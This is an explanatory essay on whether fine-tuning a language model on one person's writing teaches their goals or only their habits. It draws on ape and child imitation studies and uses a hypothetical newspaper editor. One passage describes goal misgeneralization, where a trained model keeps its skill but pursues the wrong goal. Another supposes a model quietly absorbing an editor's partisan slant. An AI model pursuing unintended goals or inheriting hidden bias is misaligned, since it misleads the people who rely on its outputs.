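# Does fine-tuning on a person's outputs teach a model their goals or only their behavior?

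## Fine-tuning, behavior and goals: the terms of the question

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples can all be one person's outputs, such as emails, corrections to other people's drafts, or answers to a questionnaire. After training on enough of them, the model may answer much as that person would, but it is less clear what it has learned. The person wrote and chose with some purpose in mind, but the examples record only the writing and the choices. A model could learn the purpose or only the behavior, and nobody could tell which from its performance on those examples. Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They distinguish imitation, which copies a person's actions, from emulation, which reproduces the result by whatever means the learner has.

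### How a model comes to write like one person

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this requires with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he is after the same one. To write a plausible continuation, such as one in which David writes a lukewarm reference, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants. So before fine-tuning starts, the model has already had to represent the aims of many people, real and fictional.

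Fine-tuning on one person trains an existing model further on demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recorded output or choice of the person, usually paired with the situation they faced. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions closer to what the person did, as measured by the training loss.

Writing assistants produce such demonstrations as a by-product. A user asks for an email, gets a draft and corrects it before sending. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on these corrections. A developer can train the model to produce the corrected text, train it to prefer the correction to the draft, or reward it for drafts that need less editing. The user's reason for the edit isn't in the data for any of these methods. Developers couldn't always get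 the reason by asking, because users may not be aware of all their own preferences, as the paper notes.

The main alternative to fine-tuning is to put the person's past outputs in the prompt, the text a model receives along with a request. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the examples don't affect later conversations that omit them. One prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gives the model background information on one participant and up to seven messages that the participant has already rated, and instructs it to predict the next rating while staying faithful to the earlier ones. Other methods fall between prompting and fine-tuning. *Personality Latents* (2026) describes learning a short list of numbers from a person's writing and feeding it into a model whose main parameters stay frozen.

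*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model reads each substantial edit and writes down a preference that would explain it, such as a liking for bullet points. When a similar task comes up, the system adds the inferred preference to the prompt. The user can read and correct this guess about what they want, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces only altered parameters. The inferred preferences resembled the true ones, but the "user" in these experiments was GPT-4 working from a written list of preferences, so there was a right answer to recover. Gao and colleagues note that real edits don't state the preference directly and can be interpreted in several ways.

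Fine-tuning and prompting can also lead to different generalizations from the same material. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail to identify A's son, though it answers easily when the sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with one-line descriptions of invented celebrities, mostly using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name before the description, the model scored near zero when it had to supply the name from the description. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt. Adding inferences drawn from the data to the training set largely closed the gap, so the gap is not a fixed property of fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*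 (2026) used artificial languages defined by grammar rules and found that fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the language used in training. These studies tested facts and grammar rather than goals, but they give good reason not to assume that a finding about a prompted model of a person holds for a fine-tuned one.

### Behavior, goals, values and personas

Behavior is what a person or a model observably does, such as the words they write or the option they choose. A goal is an outcome that a person acts to bring about and would pursue by other means if the usual ones failed. A commuter who takes the ferry when the bridge is closed has the goal of getting to work, whereas a tram that runs the same route every morning stops at the barrier. Records of their positions would look much the same until the bridge closed.

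*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. It defines a goal as a state that exists before the action begins, can be realized by different means, and persists during the action. The second condition is the easiest to test from outside the agent, while the other two require some view of what happens inside it.

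A value is more general than a goal. It is a lasting standard by which a person ranks outcomes, and particular goals follow from it. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), values apply across situations and serve as criteria for judging actions and people, and each person orders them by importance. Two people can both care about achievement and about other people's welfare, and differ only in which they put first when the two conflict. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values' influence on everyday decisions, so a person's own account of why they did something is useful but inconclusive evidence.

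Researchers who study language models often use "value" in a weaker sense. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses the word for any general consideration that influences a model's answers to subjective questions, such as "playfulness & humor". A model has a value in this sense if its answers lean a certain way. This describes the model's behavior and leaves open whether the model would find another way to reach the same end.

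A persona is a consistent pattern of behavior in a model that can be described as a character. Marks and colleagues use the word for the characters that a model learns to simulate in pretraining. A model has probably learned a character like "terse wire-service editor" before anyone fine-tunes it on a particular editor's work. It might then match that work by simulating the stock character, and so pick up habits the editor never had.

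### An editor who cuts adjectives

Suppose a newspaper fine-tunes a model on thousands of its reporters' drafts, each paired with the version that one editor sent to print. All of them are political stories, and in every one the editor cut the adjectives. For example, the editor changed "The embattled minister unveiled a controversial budget" to "The minister unveiled a budget." The model learns to make the same cuts.

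The editor could have made the cuts for either of two standard newsroom reasons, brevity and neutrality. Media Helping Media's *Quick Guide* to adjectives, a checklist for journalists, says that every word should be necessary and that a journalist who uses a word like "tragic" is telling readers how to feel. Reuters, in the 2008 edition of its journalism handbook, likewise asks reporters to omit needless words and not to overdo adjectives, and separately asks them to keep their opinions out of the news. Either goal would explain every cut in the newspaper's files, and so would the rule "delete adjectives" with no goal behind it. Ten thousand more stories of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because each new cut would also fit all three.

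A short, slanted sentence with no adjective would distinguish an editor who wants neutrality from one who wants only brevity. An example is "The minister failed to comment." Reuters warns its reporters that "fail" in this phrase can imply an editorial judgment. Changing it to "did not comment" saves no words, so only the editor who wants neutrality has a reason to make the change. An editor who only follows the bare rule would also leave the sentence alone, because it has no adjective, so another case is needed to distinguish following the rule from wanting brevity.

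| New sentence | "Delete adjectives" | Brevity alone | Neutrality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister failed to comment. | No change | No change | "did not comment" |
| The minister made a decision to resign. | No change | "decided to resign" | No change |
| Police asked the minister about the alleged bribe. | Cuts "alleged" | Cuts "alleged" | No change |

The last row assumes that no word like "alleged" came up in the training stories. Cutting "alleged" makes the sentence shorter but less fair, because an allegation then reads as a fact. Most real editors want copy that is both short and fair, so this case is the informative one for them because they have to choose between the two aims. It tests the ordering that Schwartz describes, which the original cuts did not test.

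These sentences are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations covered by the training examples. The only difference that matters is that the candidate explanations no longer make the same predictions; the sentences are no harder than the training stories.

A model can fail on such cases in two ways, and only one of them bears on goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish between agents trained by reward that lose their skill outside the training distribution and those that keep the skill but pursue the wrong goal. If the newspaper's model turns a Portuguese story into gibberish, it has lost the skill, and the failure isn't evidence about whether it learned the editor's aims. If it trims the story expertly but leaves all the slant in, it has kept the skill without the editor's neutrality. A plain error count would not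 separate these two failures.

### Three things "learning the goal" can mean

If the editor's goal was neutrality, someone who claims that the model has learned this goal might mean that the model can state it. When asked why the editor cuts adjectives, the model answers that the editor wants to keep opinion out of the news. This answer is weak evidence by itself, because a model that was never trained on the editor's work could produce it from the style guides in its pretraining data. The answer is stronger evidence if it identifies what is peculiar to this editor, and if it changes when the training data come from an editor with different aims.

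A correct statement also doesn't guarantee matching behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior. They got much better at it, but the fine-tuning also changed the behavior they were predicting. The Llama model changed most, and its self-description afterwards partly matched the model as it was before fine-tuning. It is also possible to follow a standard without being able to state it, as some people do when they edit consistently.

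The claim might instead mean that the model acts toward the goal in new situations. Such a model would change "failed to comment", keep "alleged", and tone down a loaded headline or a one-sided choice of quotations, even though the training stories covered none of these cases. The forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* uses this sense. It distinguishes between a model being able to recognize a value once someone has labeled it and tending to follow that value when only examples point to it.

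On the strongest reading, the model has the goal as its own. This is hard to assess partly because it is unclear what would count as having a goal. People say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to trying. Sen Sharma and colleagues recount that some philosophers think having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Some researchers warn that a system trained to mimic human language will look purposeful regardless. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts the existing tests into those that examine behavior and those that examine internal states, and finds unresolved assumptions in both. It argues that calling a system goal-directed describes how well a certain formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measurement. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether a model has a goal of its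 own.

It does have a practical side, though. An actor who plays an incorruptible judge may still cheat on his taxes. Similarly, the newspaper's model might pursue neutrality whenever it is asked to edit as this editor would, but not when a reader asks it to summarize a party conference. A goal that operates only during the impersonation would be enough to guide new editing work, but it would not govern what the model does elsewhere.

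### Who needs the answer

For some purposes the question doesn't need an answer. If the newspaper will only ever give the model political stories like those it was trained on, a model that has learned only "delete adjectives" will work as well as one that has learned the goal behind the rule.

The distinction matters more to people who build digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one individual's real responses in order to answer new questions as that person would. On those new questions, a model that has copied the person's habits may answer differently from one that has learned their goals. The usual accuracy figures may not reveal the difference. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) evaluates models that predict a person's personality scores and finds that many of them stay close to the population average. Since most people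 are near the average, such a model has a low average error but may reflect nothing about the individual. A twin of the editor could likewise score well by predicting what editors in general do.

Some people hope that a model trained on enough human writing and human choices will come to share human values, but even data chosen to display good values can have other effects. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data, through its stages of training, using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other. The model favored safety-related values more after training on example responses, then less after training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In many models, the ranking of values closely tracked how readily the model refuses requests, so what looks like a set of values may in part be one behavior.

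It is also risky to assume the opposite, as developers tend to do when they train a model on first-person replies to give it a character and expect it to learn only those replies. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, point out that this assumption is rarely stated, and doubt that it is true. The newspaper might want only a house style from its editor. If the editor also cut a little more from stories that flattered one particular party, the newspaper would be counting on the model not to pick that up.

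## What apes and children copy: actions or results

When the newspaper's editor cuts an adjective, the cut is an action, the shorter sentence is its result, and the goal is a story closer to what the editor wants. A learner could pick up any one of these and miss the others. Psychologists who study how apes and children learn by watching have designed demonstrations that separate actions, results and goals to see which the learner follows.

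### Imitation, emulation and goal emulation

Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, divide what an observer can take from a demonstration into actions, results and goals. Actions are the demonstrator's movements, results are the changes those movements make in the world, and goals are what the demonstrator is trying to bring about. They later added context, such as whether the demonstrator's hands were free, because it affects how an observer should interpret the other three.

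Suppose a woman taps the lid of a stuck jar with a spoon and then twists it off. A boy who taps and twists the lid of the next jar has imitated her. If he opens it by holding the lid under hot water instead, he has emulated her, because he has reproduced the result by his own means. Now suppose she taps and twists but the lid doesn't move. The boy has no result to reproduce, so if he finds a way to open the jar, he may be guided by what she was trying to do. Carpenter and Call use the term goal emulation for reproducing what a demonstrator was trying to accomplish, regardless of the demonstrator's actions or their result.

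Researchers define imitation differently. Carpenter and Call use "mimicry" for copying movements alone and reserve "imitative learning" for copying the action, result and goal together. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, require only that an observer learn something specific about the form of an act by watching it. This broader definition is more useful for studying language models because it doesn't assume that an imitator knows what the action is for.

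The child psychologist David Wood introduced the term "emulation" in the late 1980s to describe children who reach the same end as a demonstrator by means they have never seen. Michael Tomasello used the term in 1990 to explain a 1987 result. Young chimpanzees had watched another chimpanzee use a T-shaped tool to rake in out-of-reach food, sometimes with a two-step technique. Chimpanzees that saw no demonstration did not learn to use the tool. The observers did, but they never learned the two-step technique. Tomasello concluded that they had learned that the tool could bring in food.

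In Tomasello's sense, an emulator learns how objects work and uses that knowledge to pursue its own goal. The chimpanzee wanted the food before it saw anyone use a rake. Its goal matched the demonstrator's only because both like to eat, and it would have learned the same thing from a demonstrator who was raking in food for somebody else. A burglar who learns how locks work by watching a locksmith can also be emulating in this sense. The term does not mean adopting the demonstrator's values, or even their goal, although in everyday English to emulate someone is to try to be like them.

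Horner and Whiten report that researchers first used "emulation" to mean copying results, and later to mean learning what an object can be used for and what causes what. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes a continuing disagreement about whether emulation involves any understanding of goals. Early accounts assumed that it did not, since an observer could work from the result alone. Experiments in which toddlers completed an adult's failed action then gave researchers a reason to treat goal emulation as separate.

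### A tube that opens in two places

Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, gave different learners different parts of the same demonstration. The task was to open a plastic tube with a cap on each end, either by removing a cap or by breaking the tube in the middle. Some subjects watched a demonstrator open it. Others saw only the action, because the experimenters had secretly fixed the tube so that the demonstrator struggled with it and failed. A third group saw only the end state, finding tubes that were already open. The rest received a closed tube without any demonstration. The subjects were 50 chimpanzees, who watched other chimpanzees, and 48 children of about two and a half, who watched an adult.

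Most of the chimpanzees opened the tube whatever they had seen, but what they had seen affected where they opened it. Those that had found an open tube tended to open theirs in the same place. Those that had watched a failed attempt tended to choose the other place. For example, if the demonstrator had tried and failed to pull off the caps, they tended to break the tube in the middle.

Seeing the demonstrator's technique seems to have made little difference to how the chimpanzees opened the tube. Of the ten that opened it after a full demonstration, two used the demonstrator's action. After a failed attempt, one in eight did. Chimpanzees that had seen no demonstrator would have matched the action about as often by chance. When Call and colleagues also counted unsuccessful tries, 48% of the chimpanzees given some kind of information used the demonstrator's action, against 15% of those given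 none. But chimpanzees that had only found an open tube used it as often as the other informed chimpanzees, so watching the action can't have been the reason for the difference.

Children were more likely to open the tube if they had watched the adult work on it, even when the adult failed. Finding an open tube on the floor did not help them much. The adult had added an unnecessary action, either twisting the cap with large wrist movements or pushing the middle up with her thumbs. Of the children who watched her, 15 used one of these two actions, and 14 of those used the one they had seen. This count includes half-hearted attempts, because the children were reluctant to break anything and only one snapped the tube.

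The evidence about goals comes from the failed attempts. Children who saw the adult fail opened the tube as often as children who saw her succeed. They could have learned from her struggle that the tube could be opened, but the children who found open tubes had better evidence of that and made less use of it. Call and colleagues conclude that the children had worked out what the adult was trying to do, which they classify as goal emulation.

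They are less sure what to conclude about the chimpanzees that opened the other part of the tube. The chimpanzees may have understood what the demonstrator wanted and tried another way to get it, or they may have learned only that the tube does not open where the demonstrator had tried. The same ambiguity would arise if the newspaper's model departed sensibly from the editor's usual method, since it might have learned a fact about sentences and nothing about the editor.

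The task was also too easy for the chimpanzees. An animal that can open the tube on its own has little reason to copy anyone. The comparison between species was uneven because the adult repeated one action exactly, while the chimpanzee demonstrators tried other actions when their usual one stopped working.

### A box with a useless hole

Horner and Whiten asked whether learners still copy an action when they can see that it achieves nothing. They built a box with a bolt covering a hole in the top and a door covering a hole in the front. The demonstrator removed the bolt and poked a stick into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. She then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out a reward. Only the steps at the front were needed to get the reward. The box came in an opaque version and a clear one, which let observers see the barrier stop the stick.

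Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda tried to get food from both boxes, and 16 children aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland, tried to get a sticker from each. Half of each group started with the opaque box. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
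| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept skipping the step when the box became opaque, as if they remembered how it worked. In two further tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would miss it, and an open path to the food over a blocked one. They therefore probably understood why the top hole was no use. The children poked the stick into the top hole about as often throughout.

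Horner and Whiten concluded that chimpanzees imitate when they can't see how something works and emulate when they can. Carpenter and Call accept the data but doubt that the chimpanzees imitated when they couldn't see the mechanism. A chimpanzee facing the opaque box might poke at the top hole because the demonstrator had drawn its attention there (local enhancement). The chimpanzees also tended to lift or slide the door as the demonstrator had, but a sliding door moves differently from a lifted one, so they could have been copying the door's movement rather than the demonstrator's actions.

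Even on the more cautious reading, how closely a chimpanzee followed the demonstration depended on what it knew about the box. Copying everything is reasonable for a learner that can't tell which steps matter. The newspaper's model is in a similar position, because its training data contain the editor's changes but not the reasons for them.

### Doors that move by themselves

An observer who sees a hand push a door, and later pushes the door, could be copying the movement of the hand or of the door. In a ghost condition, experimenters make the object move with no demonstrator acting on it, often using fishing line. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* (2020) describes a nut-cracking study in which experimenters hung a hammer on clear line so that they could raise it above a nut and let it drop.

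A ghost condition shows observers an object's movement and the result without anyone performing the action. If observers match the movement of a door that slides by itself as often as one that somebody pushes, they didn't need to see the action. If they match it only when somebody pushes the door, the demonstrator must have contributed something. The test has to measure the direction in which observers slide the door, because they can open it without copying what they saw. *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* describes an earlier ghost test in which all eight chimpanzees and all eight children opened a sliding door, whether or not they slid it in the direction they had seen.

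Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Push or pull*, tested all four species of great ape and children between 12 and 24 months old, using a box with a door that opened in either direction. Some subjects watched a demonstrator push or pull the door, and others saw it swing open by itself. Most of the apes opened the box with or without a demonstration, but what they saw did not affect which way they opened it. The 18-month-olds copied the demonstrator's action. The 24-month-olds did too, and they also copied the direction of the door that moved by itself.

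This result fits poorly with the idea that apes specialize in copying results, because the apes copied neither results nor actions, while the oldest children copied both. But as with the tube, the apes could already do the task.

A ghost condition also removes more than the action. A door that opens by itself has no goal, so an observer who relies on goals has none to infer. There may also be no companion present, which could matter to a social animal. The condition may not completely remove the idea of an agent, since a child could imagine someone behind the movement. *The Ghosts in the Computer* considers this possibility and notes that children as young as 17 months learn from ghost conditions, which is surprising given how little information the conditions contain.

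### Why children copy useless actions

Overimitation is copying actions that visibly contribute nothing to the result. The children who kept poking the stick into the top of the clear box are the standard example. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), later experiments found the same behavior in adults and in several cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans.

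Horner and Whiten tried to rule out the most obvious explanation, that children were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. So in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded. The children copied the useless steps anyway. Most then put the bolt and the door back before calling her, which removed the visible evidence of what they had done.

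Another explanation is that children misunderstand the box. Adults usually have a reason for what they do deliberately, so a child may assume that the poke at the top does something, even without knowing what. Horner and Whiten doubt that the children simply lacked the causal knowledge. In other experiments, children of this age could tell which parts of a sequence mattered, and in the pilot study, children still copied the useless steps when the experimenters simplified the box.

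The effect of age is also evidence against the view that children copy irrelevant actions because of a simple misunderstanding. *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning* (McGuigan and Whiten, 2009) cites earlier studies in which this copying increased between the ages of three and five. Five-year-olds know more about sticks and barriers than three-year-olds, so if ignorance were the cause, the copying should decrease with age. A subtler misunderstanding could still explain the increase, because older children may also have learned that adults often have good reasons for steps that look pointless.

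The main alternative explanation is that children take the demonstration as a lesson in how people do the task, much as they learn to clink glasses before drinking. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions, and that they may pay more attention to the demonstrator's actions and see them as purposeful. Carpenter and Call add that people copy one another partly to show that they are alike or are sharing something. They cite evidence that infants copy an adult's actions more when the adult is interacting with them, and mostly reproduce the result when they watch from a distance.

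Copying in an empty room is consistent with the convention account, since people follow conventions when they are alone. It is harder to reconcile with the narrower idea that children copy to please the person watching. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* suggests that two processes are involved. Children copied a kind demonstrator and an unkind one equally, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they copy to get closer to someone likable. But they preferred the kind demonstrator's method once they knew that the task had more than one solution, which suggests that social preferences matter when the child has a choice.

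Culture may affect how much children overimitate. Earlier studies outside the West had found little difference between populations, but all of those populations had a long history of contact with Western societies. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, Berl and Hewlett (2015) therefore tested hunter-gatherers and neighboring farmers in the Central African Republic, and they did find variation.

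On any of these accounts, a child can want the sticker, know how to get it, and still copy a step that doesn't help. Exact copying is therefore poor evidence that a learner has missed the goal. If the newspaper's model reproduced one of the editor's pointless habits, that alone wouldn't show that the model had failed to learn the editor's goal.

### Do children imitate and apes emulate?

By the end of the twentieth century, many researchers summarized the evidence by calling children imitators and chimpanzees emulators. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) argued in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* that this summary was wrong about chimpanzees, for two reasons.

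The first was that chimpanzees keep up local traditions. If they learned only about results, each animal would find its own method and the group's tradition should soon disappear. Diffusion experiments test this by training one chimpanzee in a method and letting others learn from it. In one experiment, chimpanzees were arranged in two chains, and each watched the one before it open a feeding device. The first animal lifted the door in one chain and slid it in the other. The chains were six and five animals long, and the last animal in each still used the first one's method, even though several chimpanzees with no demonstrator had discovered one method or the other on their own.

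Their other reason came from the ghost conditions, in which an object moves by itself. An emulator should do well in these conditions, because it is supposed to learn from how objects move, but chimpanzees failed to reproduce the movements. Whiten and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees rely on imitation more than researchers had thought, although they also emulate in some situations.

Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, replied that the failures might be due more to what ghost conditions leave out. They compared the three published ghost studies of chimpanzees, which had conflicting results. In one, the chimpanzees learned from neither the ghost condition nor a live demonstrator. In another, they learned only from the demonstrator. In the third, they learned something from the ghost condition, but only when another chimpanzee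 was in the room.

Tennie and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could learn to solve a problem by seeing the result, with another chimpanzee present, but not the action they would need to perform. A peanut lay out of reach at the bottom of a narrow upright tube, and the chimpanzees could get it by fetching water in their mouths and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floated up. None of the chimpanzees tested had ever solved this. Thirteen watched another chimpanzee do it. Fourteen saw a person pour water in from a bottle, after which a chimpanzee beside them took the peanut. Five of the first group then succeeded, as did three of the second, who had never seen any chimpanzee spit into the tube. Both groups did better than in their earlier attempts.

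The three successes after the bottle are good evidence that chimpanzees can emulate, since the chimpanzees had to supply the action themselves. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence. Tennie and colleagues found no significant difference and inferred that seeing the action gave no advantage, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. They also proposed that wild traditions might spread by reinvention, with each chimpanzee seeing what is possible and working out the method for itself. This would explain traditions without imitation, provided that a single chimpanzee could have invented each one.

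Another reply to Whiten and colleagues was to look for imitation where there is no result to copy. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, objected that problem-solving tasks don't separate information about actions from information about objects, so an ape that has learned how a device moves can look like an imitator. They found that untrained chimpanzees did not copy new actions. Carpenter and Call describe a related test in which a person got an ordinary result in an odd style, such as pressing a light panel with a fist. Three young chimpanzees reproduced the result more often than they would have without a demonstration, but they did not copy the style.

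In "do as I do" tests, experimenters train an ape to copy movements on request and then test it on new ones. Carpenter and Call report that two young chimpanzees copied about a third of a set of new actions after several weeks of this training. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (2018) cites such tests as direct evidence that apes can imitate, though less exactly than children. It also describes a young chimpanzee that made nut-cracking movements while watching an older one crack nuts. The young chimpanzee had no hammer or nut, so it can't have been reproducing a result. Apes may be able to copy actions without being much inclined to, and much of the dispute has been about whether the experiments measure ability or inclination.

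The evidence from ghost displays has also become less decisive. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that monkeys learned from a computer's choices when each choice was clearly connected to the observer's reward. An animal that ignores a door moved by a string may not see how the door's movement is connected to a reward.

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review that is generally skeptical of sharp contrasts between humans and other apes, concedes that overimitation is the best case for one. It reports no known evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant. But it notes that overimitation studies rarely check how people copy the irrelevant action. A child who pokes a stick into the top of the box reproduces what the demonstrator's stick did, but she may hold and move the stick differently.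 Strictly speaking, she would then be emulating a useless result rather than copying the demonstrator's action.

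## How experiments show that a learner has copied a goal

When a demonstration succeeds, copying the action, reproducing the result and pursuing the goal usually look alike. One way to tell them apart is to change the situation the learner faces. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) gives the example of an animal that gets water by copying how an expert walks to it, but fails when it can only reach the water by climbing. Developmental psychologists often change the demonstration instead. They have an adult fail, slip, or do something the hard way, and watch what the child does next.

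### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects made in the laboratory, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart under a hard pull. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Ten others saw the adult's hand slip off the end three times and never saw the dumbbell come apart. The demonstrations with the other objects were similar. In one, the second group saw the adult try to press a button with a stick and miss it to the left, then to the right, then above. His face and words gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

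Children who had only seen an adult try and fail to perform an act performed it themselves in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for children who had seen the adult succeed. The rate was 24% for ten children who saw no demonstration, and 20% for ten who watched the adult handle the objects without attempting the act. Children who had seen only failures were also about as quick as those who had seen successes, with little trial and error.

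The children did pay attention to the adult's movements. Nine of the ten who watched the aimless handling copied at least one of its arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward. They seem to have copied the movement when they saw no purpose behind it and completed the intended act when they saw one.

Seeing a hand slip off a dumbbell might also simply suggest to a child that the dumbbell comes apart, and the chimpanzee tube study had the same ambiguity. To test this, Meltzoff showed sixty more 18-month-olds either a person failing to pull the dumbbell apart or a mechanical device whose pincers pulled and slipped in much the same way. Of the children who had watched the person, 60% pulled it apart, compared with only 10% of those who had watched the device, although both groups had paid close attention. The movement alone was therefore not enough to produce the higher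 rate. But no group saw the device succeed, so part of the difference could come from a reluctance to copy machines at all.

### Leaving out the accident

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, let infants see the result of an adult's actions and varied whether she seemed to intend them. Twenty infants watched her perform two actions on an object, followed by an interesting result such as colored lights coming on. She said "There!" after an intended action and "Woops!" after an accidental one. The infants copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones.

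Carpenter and Call add that the two kinds of action looked very similar and their order varied, so the infants couldn't have managed this by copying whatever came last. When the adult said "There!" after both actions, infants typically copied both, so when they copied only one, it wasn't because they couldn't remember two.

The infants may have understood that the adult didn't mean to do it. Or they may have learned only that "Woops!" tends to follow actions that aren't worth repeating, which doesn't require understanding anyone's intentions. The experiment shows that the infants copied selectively, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

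### A lamp switched on with the head

In a study by Meltzoff, two-thirds of 14-month-olds who had seen an adult light up a box by touching it with her forehead did the same a week later, even though using a hand is easier. To explain this, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, proposed that the infants had noticed the adult's hands were free and concluded that she must have some reason for using her head.

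To test this, they showed 27 infants of the same age an adult with a blanket. For 13 infants, the blanket lay loosely around her shoulders, leaving her hands free. For the other 14, she said she was cold and held the blanket closed with both hands. In the figures published in 2002, 69% of the first group later used their heads, compared with 21% of the second. The 2001 report gives 75% and 27%, though its count of 11 infants who didn't copy the adult with occupied hands matches the later figure of 21%. Six of those 11 pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling, which suggests they remembered what she had done.

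Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation, meaning that infants copy an unusual method only if it seems to be the sensible choice for them too. But every infant also touched the lamp with a hand, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so they didn't need the head touch to get the light. Gergely and colleagues suggest that the infants had a further aim, either to investigate what the head was good for or to remind the adult of her funny action.

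Other researchers have proposed explanations that involve no reasoning about the adult's choices. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, thought that the strange sight of an adult wrapped tightly in a blanket might make infants pay less attention to her head. They first reproduced the original difference. Then they had the adult wear the blanket through a five-minute warm-up, in which she played ball by kicking it. Her hands were just as occupied during the demonstration, yet 11 of 15 infants now copied the head touch. When they put red smiley faces on the table as a distraction in the hands-free version, 8 of 15 copied it, which is fewer than without the faces, but the difference could be due to chance.

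Beisert and colleagues conclude that their results rule out the rational account. That may be too strong, because an infant who has just spent five minutes with an adult who kicks the ball might decide that the game is to avoid using hands.

A third account, which Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011, is that infants copy more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend forward, and only the adult with free hands did the same. Paulus and colleagues found more copying when the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table than when she held them in the air. In another paper that year, they added that copying also depends on whether the action has an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results in that other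 paper can be explained differently. Posture also can't explain why infants copied the adult once they were used to the blanket.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) did not reproduce the original difference. Nearly half of the 63 children copied the head touch, whether or not they had seen the adult's hands. Some of the children took part in a laboratory and the rest at home or in day care.

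| | Copied with hands free | Copied with hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues, 2002 figures | 69% | 21% |
| A later replication, adult says she is cold | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | Not tested | 73% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

Heimann and colleagues point out that their adult never shivered or said she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she needed the blanket. But an earlier study, which tied the adult's hands to the table, found the effect in 12-month-olds without any such remark, though not in 9-month-olds. In the later replication listed in the table, the effect was much weaker when the adult neither spoke to the infants nor looked at them, which suggests that the infants were partly responding to being taught.

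The difference therefore does occur under some conditions, but it is weak evidence that 14-month-olds reason about what an adult was free to do. The failed-attempt result is better supported, partly because the tube study found a similar result in older children. Copying that looks guided by a goal can also result from where a learner happens to be looking, and anyone who tests a model this way will need to rule out the equivalent explanation for the model.

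### Choice imitation and goal emulation as calculations

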